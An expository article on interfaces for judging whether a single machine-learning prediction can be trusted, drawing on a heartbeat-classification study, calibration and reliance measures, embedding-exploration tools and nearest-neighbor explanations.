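# Interfaces that help people judge whether a single model prediction can be trusted

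## What does it mean to judge a single prediction?

Machine-learning models assist with many decisions that people make one at a time. A physician looking at the trace of a single heartbeat and the label a model has assigned to it must decide whether to accept the label, reject it, or ask for more tests first. Someone who uses a model to check a photographed mole or a doubtful claim faces the same choice. Each such input is a case, and deciding what to do with the model's label for it is case-by-case assessment. Some interfaces are designed specifically to help people make that decision well.

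Judging a single prediction means deciding whether to act on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes this from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A hospital judges the model when it installs the software, but a physician still has to judge each prediction because even a good model gets some wrong.

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built an interface for this heartbeat decision and tried it with 14 physicians and medical students. A model here is a program that turns an input into a prediction, and it gets its internal settings from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Those examples are called the training data. For this model, they were 81,123 single heartbeats that physicians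 had labeled with four classes, the categories among which the model chooses. A beat can be normal, supraventricular ectopic (it starts too early, from somewhere above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular ectopic (it starts in the lower chambers), or fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat).

The model computes a long series of intermediate numbers to get from the trace to the label. The last set before the class probabilities, 32 numbers in this model, is the beat's embedding, and beats that the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The model uses the embedding to compute a predicted probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Designers can add a feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that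 a patient has the flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

The model correctly classified 98.3% of 20,284 beats held out from training. A program that always answered "normal" would score 89.3%, because that is the share of beats that are normal, so the overall accuracy may reassure a physician more than it should. The figures that Suresh and colleagues give for each class are quite different from that total. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming that the test beats have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

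| True class | Share of beats | Model's accuracy on them | Mistakes per 10,000 beats | Possible chance that a label naming this class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% | about 36 | 98.5% to 100% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% | about 31 | 83% to 100% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% | about 80 | 68% to 100% |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% | about 24 | 28% to 100% |

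Supraventricular beats are rare, and yet they account for nearly half of all the mistakes. The model misses roughly three in ten of them.

The accuracy column shows that the model correctly labels 70.4% of the beats that really are fusion beats. The physician doesn't know whether this beat is one of them. She knows only that the label reads "fusion" and wants the chance that it is right, which also depends on how many beats of other classes get the same label. That number can't be worked out from the accuracy figures. If the model never mislabeled other beats as "fusion", every fusion label would be correct. If all of its mistakes on other beats were labeled "fusion", the label would cover about 56 true fusion beats and about 146 false ones, and would be right only 28% of the time. The actual chance is somewhere between 28% and 100%.

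Physicians face the same problem with screening tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) uses the standard example of mammography, in which a test detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have the disease. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but 99 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer. People who neglect the base rate, including physicians, often give a figure close to 80%. The base rate also depends on the setting. On a ward full of patients with rhythm problems, abnormal beats would be more common than in the table, and the chance that a given label is right would change even if the model's accuracy on each class stayed the same.

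A classifier's accuracy may also rest on an accident of the data. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier shouldn't be expected to work on text from other sources.

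### What a probability adds

The predicted probability at least belongs to the beat in question. Whether it means what it appears to mean is another matter. A network of this kind ends in one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the usual last step, the softmax function, converts them:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and add up to one, like probabilities. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right.

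When they do match, the model is calibrated. Formally, for every value $b$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid \hat p_y(X) = b) = b$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ its true class and $\hat p_y$ the probability that the model attaches to class $y$. In words: collect all the beats to which the model gives a 0.9 probability of being normal, and nine in ten of them should turn out to be normal. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, put the number to the people in their experiment in about this form, as how many times out of ten the model is correct on similar individuals. They first checked that it was true of their models, which is a step that designers can't skip. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that advances in neural networks have complex effects on calibration, so a newer model isn't automatically a better calibrated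 one.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes the condition above from a weaker one, calibration on average, which requires only that the mean predicted probability equal the overall rate of the event. A model can meet this weaker condition while being badly overconfident on hard beats and underconfident on easy ones.

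Even the strict condition doesn't guarantee that a score helps someone judge a single prediction. A program that gave every beat a 0.893 probability of being "normal" would be calibrated on this dataset, but useless for telling one beat from another. A calibrated score is also an average over a group. Suppose 100 beats get a score of 0.9. Of these, 80 come from ordinary patients, and 76 of those labels are right. The other 20 come from patients with an unusual condition, and only 14 of those labels are right. The score matches the 90% accuracy across all 100 beats, but is far too high for the 20, where accuracy is 70%. Some methods calibrate a model for many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues judge that they need an impractical amount of data in common situations, such as choosing among a moderately large number of classes.

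Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't show why a model is uncertain. Suppose a model gives a beat 0.6 for supraventricular and 0.4 for normal. Suresh and colleagues describe several possible reasons for such a split, and they call for different responses. The trace itself may be ambiguous, since some normal beats look very much like supraventricular ones; in that case another test could help. The training data may contain too few beats like this one, and then a physician who has seen many of them has good reason to prefer her own reading. Or the labels may reflect information the model never received. The physicians who labeled this dataset could see the beats before and after each one, while the model gets a single beat, so the data contain near-identical traces with different labels. In that case, the obvious response is to look at the rest of the strip.

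Researchers call the ambiguity in the input aleatoric uncertainty and the gaps in what the model has learned epistemic uncertainty. The two are hard to separate in language models too. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that common uncertainty scores for these models fail to distinguish them, even in combination. Disagreement among experts makes the problem worse, because measuring how often a model is right requires a right answer for each case. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the usual methods for correcting a model's confidence scores fit them to data with a single label per case, so a radiologist who sees 90% beside "malignant" can't tell from the number how much other radiologists would agree.

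### How to tell good judgment from mere acceptance

Experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can grade each decision to accept or reject a prediction. Accepting a wrong prediction is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe behavior, whereas *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "trust" to mean an attitude, and someone can distrust a system and still follow it.

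The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of predictions that a user accepts. It has to be reported separately for correct and wrong predictions, because a single overall rate combines helpful and harmful acceptance. In the heartbeat study, "not sure" did not count as agreement, so a physician who wanted more tests before committing to a correct label lowered the agreement rate without rejecting the label.

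An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. A model labels 100 heartbeats, 80 of them correctly. A physician reviews the labels using each of three screens.

| Screen | Accepts, of 80 correct labels | Accepts, of 20 wrong labels | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 40 (50%) | 4 (20%) | 9% |
| Label plus a banner praising the model | 64 (80%) | 10 (50%) | 14% |
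| Label plus information about this beat | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 6% |

With the banner, the physician's acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels both rise by 30 points, so she is no better than before at telling them apart. Only the last screen improves her judgment, because she accepts more of the correct labels and no more of the wrong ones.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory makes the distinction exact by measuring sensitivity (the ability to tell signal from noise) separately from the criterion (how much evidence a person requires before saying yes). Sensitivity is $d' = z(\text{agreement when correct}) - z(\text{agreement when wrong})$, where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first two screens, $d'$ is 0.84, so the banner changed only the criterion. For the third screen,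 $d'$ is 1.68.

The banner doesn't necessarily do harm. If the physician reads heartbeats much worse than the model does, following it more often will give her more correct answers in total, and an experiment that measures only final accuracy will look like a success. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting deceptive reviews, where the model was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. Every feature on the screen made people accept the model's predictions more often, whether the model was right or wrong, and accuracy still rose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and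 the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They first measure how often the person sides with the AI when the two disagree. Then they calculate the best result anyone could get by siding with it exactly that often. The gap between this result and the person's actual result is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The gap between this result and the best possible result at any rate of following is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

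Their restriction to disagreements addresses a weakness of plain agreement rates. A physician who accepts "normal" may have seen for herself that the beat was normal and ignored the model. To rule this out, experimenters can ask for her own answer first, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% of cases where it was wrong. So people have some ability to tell the difference, though not much, and they usually keep their first answer.

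All these measures depend on the outcome, which a physician doesn't yet know when deciding whether to trust a prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this makes the usual definition of appropriate reliance a poor guide to conduct. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and get the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The definition calls it appropriate to follow the model in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper prefers to judge the user's strategy, which should be to follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. That seems right as advice to a user, but the two agreement rates are still useful. Over many cases the effects of chance average out, and the rates show whether people accept correct predictions more often than wrong ones. They don't account for how much harm each error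 causes. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but is still right to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma is so much more harmful. For the same reason, asking for more tests can be the best response to a label that is probably correct.

### Two meanings of "case-based"

Judging case by case means deciding about each prediction separately. It is easy to confuse with case-based reasoning, which means working out a new problem by recalling similar old ones, as a physician does when a trace reminds her of a patient from last year. The heartbeat interface involves both, since it shows a physician similar beats from the training data to help her judge the beat in front of her. The purpose is to judge the single prediction, and past cases are one way to do that. She could also judge it without them, by stretching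 the trace a little to see whether the label changes. A lecturer might show the same past beats to explain what the model has learned, without judging any single prediction.

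## How does this differ from exploring a model or a dataset?

Other tools suit the lecturer's purpose better, and many of them plot a model's embeddings as points in two or three dimensions. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* notes that people mostly use those tools to explore what a model has learned in general or to find structure in a dataset, not to judge a single prediction.

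All three purposes can apply to the same data. Suppose the model labels a beat "fusion". The physician wants to know whether that label is right. An engineer who maintains the model may want to know whether it recognizes fusion beats by their shape or by some quirk of the recording equipment. A cardiologist doing research may ask whether the fusion beats in the collection fall into two kinds that textbooks don't separate, and whether any particular label is correct hardly matters for that question.

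| | Judging one prediction | Learning what a model has learned | Finding structure in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | A physician with a patient | A machine-learning researcher or engineer | A linguist or biologist |
| Question | Should I accept this label? | What does the model respond to, and where does it go wrong? | What patterns does this collection contain? |
| Time available | A minute or two | Half an hour to months | Half an hour to months |
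| What the tool must show | Evidence for and against this label | The model's behavior over many inputs | The whole collection, and where to start looking |
| Success | A right decision on this case | A true general claim about the model | A pattern worth following up |

The times are rough estimates. Participants in the heartbeat study had up to 36 beats to review in sessions that averaged 52 minutes, including demonstrations and interviews. That leaves less than a minute and a half per beat for someone who reviewed all 36. A physician at work may have more or less time.

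Because success means something different in the two tasks, a misleading display can do more harm when someone is judging a single prediction than when someone is exploring. A linguist who follows a false lead loses an afternoon and will probably discover the mistake when she goes back to the texts, while a physician who acts on a misleading display may have no later step at which to catch it. The physician also starts with the case her patient brings, whereas someone exploring a model or a dataset has to decide where to look. That is often the hardest part of exploring, and much of the design of exploratory tools goes into helping with it.

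### Mapping a whole model

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped an entire network because looking at one image at a time gave them no overview. Their network, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into classes such as "fireboat" and "streetcar". They ran a million photographs through it, picked one random patch from each, and recorded how strongly the units in one layer responded to that patch. These responses, or activations, are similar to the heartbeat model's embedding, except that they describe a patch and can come from the middle of the network.

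They then used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges long lists of numbers on a flat page so that similar lists tend to land near each other. They laid a grid over the page and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, a program made a picture by adjusting an image step by step until the network's response to it resembled the average. Each cell is also labeled with the class whose score its average activation raises most. In one middle layer, the map runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then to beaches and open water.

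A user can also compare the activations that favor one class with those that favor another. Carter and colleagues did this for "grey whale" and "great white shark" and found a picture on the shark side that looked like the red stitching of a baseball. The network seemed to have one detector that responded to both stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark", and with a bigger baseball it changed to "baseball".

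One doctored photograph is weak evidence, so the researchers tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches switched the label to the intended class in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best size and corner. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it didn't work just by covering up the whale. These tests turned an oddity on a map into a general claim about the network, which held up reasonably well, though only on one network and on images from its own training data. Not every comparison of two classes turns up such a patch.

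The atlas would be little help with a single photograph. It can show someone with a picture of a whale and a ball that the ball might have misled the network, but not whether it did. The atlas also has limits as a basis for general claims. It covers only what the sampled images contain, its layout depends on the algorithm's settings, and atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

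Carter and colleagues also acknowledge that the atlas hides how the network combines simple parts into more complex ones. Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder to recover some of this. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes using many directions at once, so for any one input nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, though in "feature attribution" the word means a part of the input. To find out what a feature stands for, they read the passages where it is strongest and give it a name, such as "legal language". The name is a guess from examples, and the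 sum only approximates $h$.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool for language models, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averages this effect over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a small privileged set, available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing stays automatic. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the company behind the research, introduces the idea with the example of a person who can describe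 her plan to go shopping but not the brain circuits that adjust her posture.

That claim is very general, and averaging over many contexts suits it. But the claim doesn't help much with checking one answer, because the concept a model is about to put into words may be the wrong one.

### Looking through a model at the data

In *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Some compared embeddings to understand how their models worked, for example to decide which one would do best on a later task. Others wanted to learn about the data itself, such as the structural relationships between protein sequences or the changing speed of plots in novels. Both groups used similar tools and ran into similar problems, so you can't tell which purpose someone has from the software they use.

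Eleven of the 13 interviewees compared the nearest neighbors of particular words or other objects, and many worried that their choice of objects was unsystematic. They also distrusted some of the maps. One stopped using t-SNE, a relative of UMAP, because with enough adjusting it would eventually show whatever the user hoped to see.

The Embedding Comparator takes over the choice of where to start. The user loads two sets of embeddings for the same vocabulary. For every word $w$, the program finds the nearest neighbors in each set, 50 by default, and calculates how far the two lists overlap:

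$$\text{overlap}(w) = \frac{|N_1(w) \cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w) \cup N_2(w)|}$$

$N_1(w)$ and $N_2(w)$ are the two lists of neighbors. If each list has 50 words and they share 25, the overlap is 25 divided by the 75 distinct words, or 0.33. The program sorts the whole vocabulary by this number and displays the words with the least and the most overlap. It shows the shared neighbors, the neighbors unique to each list, and small plots of their positions beside each word. A map of all the words stays in view, and the user can select a region to limit the display to the words there.

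Boggust and colleagues describe a linguist who compares embeddings from books of 1900–1910 with embeddings from books of 1990–2000. The words with the least overlap include "gay", which changed from "happy" to "homosexual", and "major", which changed from a military sense to "important". Linguists already knew about these changes, so the example mainly shows that the tool can find real ones. Other words on the list may deserve study.

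In a trial with 15 people who had experience with embeddings, participants reached their first insight after 1 minute 16 seconds on average, against 8 minutes 13 seconds when they wrote code in a notebook. They also had 10.7 insights instead of 4.1. In the notebook, nine of them looked up words that they already expected to have changed, and participants rarely found anything surprising. An insight was any meaningful similarity or difference that a participant pointed out, and the definition didn't require a check that it was true. Counting insights suits exploration, but it wouldn't suit a physician judging a prediction about a heartbeat, because a right decision matters more to the patient than the number of interesting observations.

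People can also use a model to explore data it wasn't trained on. Carter and colleagues suggest building an activation atlas from an unfamiliar set of images, which would make the atlas a kind of histogram of the concepts in them. Sparse autoencoders can do something similar for text. An analyst with a large collection of complaints can use one to list the features present in each complaint, then look for features that are more common among the complaints a company upheld than among those it rejected. The result is a hypothesis, and the analyst still has to read some of the complaints, because a feature's name may fit it badly and a difference may come from something incidental, such as a standard form. An occasional mislabeled complaint has little effect on a pattern across thousands, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding that particular complaint.

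### One list, three designs

A list of nearest neighbors can serve all three purposes, and the design changes with each.

The physician starts with a beat she didn't choose. The interface finds the 50 training beats whose embeddings are closest to that beat's. It has to show their labels, because she wants to know whether similar beats have the label the model proposes, and their traces, so that she can judge whether they look alike. The designers considered spacing the neighbors by their distance from the beat, but distances between embeddings mean nothing to a physician and the neighbors often overlapped, so they only ordered them from most to least similar. An earlier viewer for word embeddings, by Heimerl and Gleicher, does plot neighbors by distance along a line, which makes more sense for an analyst who is studying the embeddings themselves.

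Someone studying a model needs at least two lists of neighbors, because one list doesn't show what would be normal. In another example from Boggust and colleagues, a researcher takes general-purpose word embeddings and trains them further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. This training changes the neighbors of "bore" from words like "carrying" to words like "boring" and "dull". The words have no class labels to show, and the researcher needs to see how the lists differ for every word, with the biggest differences at the top.

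The linguist's screen looks much the same, but she is comparing texts. Both sets of embeddings should come from the same method, so that differences between the lists reflect the books and not the method. The Embedding Comparator also usefully lets her change the length of the lists. With short lists, "les" has the same few French neighbors in both periods, which suggests that some French got into a collection of English books. With longer lists, the names of days and months stand out because their wider set of neighbors has stayed the same.

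An odd neighbor can lead to a good discovery when someone is exploring a model or dataset, but it can leave someone judging a single prediction unsure what to decide. In the film-review example, "generous" moved toward negative words, and the researcher found out why by searching the reviews, where people wrote that two stars out of ten was being overly generous. In the heartbeat study, one participant thought neighbors labeled "ventricular ectopic" were normal and didn't know what to make of the output, but still had to decide about the beat.

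### Where the purposes overlap

A tool that deals with one input doesn't always help people judge one prediction. An attribution graph, for example, describes how a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes are features of the kind that a sparse autoencoder finds, and its links are estimates of how much each feature strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the next word. Researchers draw these graphs mainly to learn how the model does a type of task, such as adding numbers, and then test their explanation on other inputs. A graph of a wrong answer can be just as accurate as a graph of a right one, so a reader may still need another source to find out whether the answer is true.

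The What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues published in 2019, also makes this distinction less clear. It lets a user change one input and see how the model's output changes, much as the physician can stretch a heartbeat. But its designers intended it mainly for people who know machine learning. The two tools offer nearly the same operation but differ in who uses it and what they do with the result.

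Physicians who judge cases also learn about the model, even if no one asks them to. In the heartbeat study, though, the experimenters told participants both to make the best decision about each beat and to get a general sense of how the model worked. After stretching some beats, one participant concluded that a beat's narrowness strongly affected the model's decision. Another noticed beats that looked abnormal but were labeled "normal", and wanted to know what that label was based on. A third thought the labels were probably right and correctly guessed that the model lacked some of the information behind them.

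The participants made these claims about the model and the data after looking at individual beats. These claims need care because the cases a person judges may not be representative. The experimenters used 12 beats for each screen, spread evenly over the four classes, and made sure that the model was wrong on four of them. A participant who took these beats as typical would have thought the model far less accurate than the 98.3% it reached on its test data. The sample on a hospital ward would be different, but there is no reason to expect it to be representative either.

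*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against inferring what people need from their job or level of expertise. For example, doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they probably need different explanations. The framework therefore describes a person's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (such as from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting.

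Suresh's doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023), groups people's needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Below them are seven objectives, such as improving a model, deciding how to use its output, or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks that a person can carry out directly, including assessing the reliability of a given prediction. Finding structure in data belongs under one of the objectives, learning about a domain. In one of Suresh's examples, a person had a model that predicted how well surgeons would perform and wanted to use it to learn what makes surgeons perform well instead of making predictions.

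People assess single predictions for different reasons. A doctor may be deciding on a treatment, while a lawyer may want to show that a decision against a client rested on an unreliable output. An engineer who assesses many predictions in turn may learn the model's strengths and limitations, which can help improve it. Knowledge of the model can also help people assess single predictions, as when doctors ask about a tool's known weaknesses so that they can allow for them in later cases.

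On this view, the "typical user" row of the table describes a tendency and shouldn't be part of the definition. Many people without training in machine learning need to know how a model behaves in general. Kaleidoscope, another tool in Suresh's thesis, lets such users turn their own sense of good model behavior into explicit tests. An engineer, meanwhile, may have to decide whether to accept a single output. The number of inputs on the screen doesn't separate the two kinds of interface either, as the attribution graph shows. The distinction depends on the task, in particular on whether the person has to decide about a specific case.

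This difference is narrower than a division between kinds of software, but it still matters when researchers test an interface. Suresh proposes comparing similar explanation techniques at the level of tasks, because researchers can observe and measure how people perform them. The two agreement rates measure how well people judge a single prediction. Without such a measure, a designer could easily mistake success at one purpose for success at another. For example, a physician might learn true and interesting things about the model but accept just as many wrong labels as before.

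Of the 58 interpretability papers that Suresh and her coauthors classified, only five mentioned assessing the reliability of a given prediction, while 21 mentioned improving a model. The papers weren't selected at random, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the field.

The framework is also relevant to choosing who takes part in such tests. Suresh suggests that medical students could stand in for doctors, who are hard to recruit, because they share the same formal knowledge. Three of the 14 participants in the heartbeat study were students. They often left the editing tool alone because they couldn't think of anything to test, and said that someone with more experience might. Formal knowledge alone seems not to have been enough for them to come up with edits to test.

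## What can similar past cases show about a prediction?

The heartbeat interface shows a physician the 50 training beats that the model treats as most similar to the one she is examining. The conclusions she can draw from them depend on how a program finds them.

The method dates from 1999, when Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues proposed using a trained model, such as a neural network or a decision tree, to measure how far apart two cases are (*Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*). The training cases closest to a new case by that measure serve as an explanation of its prediction. They thought this suited medicine because doctors learn and work by evaluating cases, and so are used to explanations based on cases.

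### Finding and displaying the neighbors

Suresh and colleagues apply the method to heartbeats in six steps:

1. Cut the trained network off at its last hidden layer, the one just before the class scores. It now outputs an embedding of 32 numbers for each beat.
2. Run all 81,123 training beats through it, and store each embedding with the beat's trace and label.
3. Run the new beat through it.
4. Calculate the distance from the new embedding to every stored one.
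5. Sort the training beats by distance and keep the 50 closest.
6. Count their labels.

The first two steps happen once, and the other four happen for each new beat. The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to 32 dimensions:

$$d(x, x_i) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x_i)\big)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the new beat, $x_i$ a training beat, and $h_j$ the $j$-th number in a beat's embedding.

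Comparing the traces directly would be simpler, but small shifts in time would distort the results. A trace has 125 measurements per second and lasts up to 1.5 seconds, so it is a list of up to about 190 numbers. If a trace were shifted by a few hundredths of a second, its tall spike would no longer line up with the original, and a number-by-number comparison would make the two look very different. Distances between embeddings reflect features that the network learned to respond to in training because they help separate the four classes, though these may not be the right features.

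The display has three parts. A histogram counts the neighbors' labels, with the most common class first. Next to it is a row of 50 dots, colored by class and ordered from most to least similar. Above the row, the interface overlays the traces of the neighbors the physician selects. She selects them by dragging a window, called a brush, along the row. The brush starts on the first five dots. If the selected beats are alike, their traces merge into nearly a single line, and an odd one stands out.

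Showing the neighbors' rank without their distance hides how similar they are. The first dot is in the same place whether the nearest beat is almost identical or very different, and even a beat unlike anything in the training data gets 50 neighbors.

### Three things to look for

The split of the neighbors' labels is the easiest to read. If 45 of the 50 neighbors are normal, the label "normal" has more support than if 25 are normal and the rest belong to various other classes.

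The split is informative because of how the network ends. As Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) explain in *NObSP*, a method for breaking predictions down into contributions from each part of the input, the last step from embedding to class score is only a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. Two beats with close embeddings must therefore get close scores:

$$|z_c(x) - z_c(x_i)| \le \lVert w_c \rVert \, d(x, x_i)$$

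So the neighbors are beats for which the network gives much the same output, and their labels show what physicians called those beats.

It also matters how close the dissenting neighbors are. Suppose 40 neighbors are normal and 10 are fusion. If the fusion beats are the 10 farthest, any list of up to 40 neighbors would contain only normal beats. If they are the 10 closest, a list of 10 would contain only fusion beats, and a list of 20 would be evenly split. The histogram is the same in both cases, but in the second the prediction depends on the designers' choice of 50 neighbors. Some systems, such as *CogCBR*, a 2026 framework that screens people's gait for signs of neurodegenerative disease, give closer cases more weight in the vote.

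Finally, the physician can check whether the neighbors' traces resemble one another and the beat she is examining. If they do, the training data probably contain plenty of similar beats, and the model is probably responding to sensible features. If the overlaid traces differ widely, either similar beats are scarce in the training data or the model missed them because it learned the wrong features.

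Suresh and colleagues describe a beat with 30 supraventricular neighbors and 20 normal ones. Among the first 15 neighbors, 3 are normal, and their traces look like the supraventricular ones and like the beat itself. So one source of the model's uncertainty is that some normal beats look like this one. Most of the last 15 neighbors have a higher T-wave, one of the bumps in a heartbeat's trace, which suggests a second source. The physician now knows to check the T-wave in her beat, which she wouldn't have learned from a probability of 0.6 alone. If the T-wave is clearly low, she has a reason to prefer "supraventricular", and if she can't tell, she can ask for more tests.

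The traces also help narrow down why a prediction is divided. When the neighbors look unlike the beat, the likely cause is a lack of similar training data. When they resemble the beat but have mixed labels, the cause may be an ambiguous trace or information that only the labelers had. The physician has to know how the labels were made to tell which of these two it is.

### When a class is rare

Ten of the 50 neighbors are fusion beats, which make up only 0.8% of the data. Fifty beats drawn at random would contain 0.4 fusion beats on average, so ten is 25 times the expected number. A physician who dismisses the ten as a small minority would miss that something about this beat places it near fusion beats.

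That doesn't make "fusion" the most likely answer. The neighbor count already reflects how rare fusion beats are. If the new beat comes from the same kind of patients as the training data, 20% is a rough estimate of the chance that it is a fusion beat, and she doesn't need to adjust it for rarity.

By the same arithmetic, the 45 normal neighbors are weaker evidence than they seem. Normal beats are 89.3% of the data, so 50 beats chosen at random would include about 45 normal ones. A physician who sees 45 therefore learns almost nothing new about whether the beat is normal. The other five are more informative, especially if they all belong to one rare class.

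If her patients differ from those in the training data, she does need to adjust. Suppose that on her ward 4% of beats are fusion and 80% are normal, and that beats of each class look the same there as in the training data. The neighbors give odds of 10 to 40 for fusion against normal. To convert those odds to the ward, multiply them by the ward's ratio of fusion to normal beats and divide by the ratio in the training data:

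$$\frac{10}{40} \times \frac{0.04 / 0.80}{0.008 / 0.893} \approx 1.4$$

Odds of 1.4 to 1 are a probability of about 58%. With the same 50 neighbors, fusion would go from a one-in-five possibility to more likely than not.

### Turning neighbors into a score

Two methods from 2018 turn this kind of evidence into a number.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbors at every layer of the network and not only the last. They used the 75 nearest training examples at each layer. For an input $x$ and a possible label $j$, they count the neighbors with a different label over all layers:

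$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

$\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the collection of labels found at layer $\lambda$. The raw count is hard to interpret, so they compare it with the counts for several hundred labeled examples that the network didn't train on, each counted against its own true label. If $A$ is the set of those counts, then

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\big|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}\big|}{|A|}$$

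is the share of known examples that have at least as much disagreement around them. The method predicts the label with the largest $p_j$. That largest value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second largest is its confidence.

Confidence can be high even when credibility is low, as an invented example shows. Suppose four layers supply 300 neighbors, and there are 750 known beats for comparison. For an ordinary beat, 30 neighbors have labels other than "normal", and 600 of the 750 known beats have at least that many mismatched neighbors, so credibility is 0.80. The next-best label has 270 mismatched neighbors, and only 15 known beats have at least that many, so its value is 0.02 and confidence is 0.98. A recording with a loose electrode, by contrast, has neighbors with all sorts of labels. "Normal" is still the best label, but 200 neighbors don't match it, and only 30 known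 beats have at least that many mismatches, so credibility falls to 0.04. The next-best label has a value of 0.03, so confidence is still 0.97 even though the training data hardly support any label.

Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on inputs that belonged to none of the classes and on inputs they had rotated by 45 degrees. The table compares the average credibility of these inputs with the average of the network's highest softmax probability.

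| Network trained to read | Unfamiliar input | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters A to J | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Photographs of objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, as it should be, though the advantage on rotated house numbers is modest. But credibility isn't the probability that a prediction is right, and on ordinary test images the softmax probabilities tracked accuracy more closely. The formula does limit false alarms. If new inputs come from the same source as the known examples, no more than about one in ten should have a credibility below 10%.

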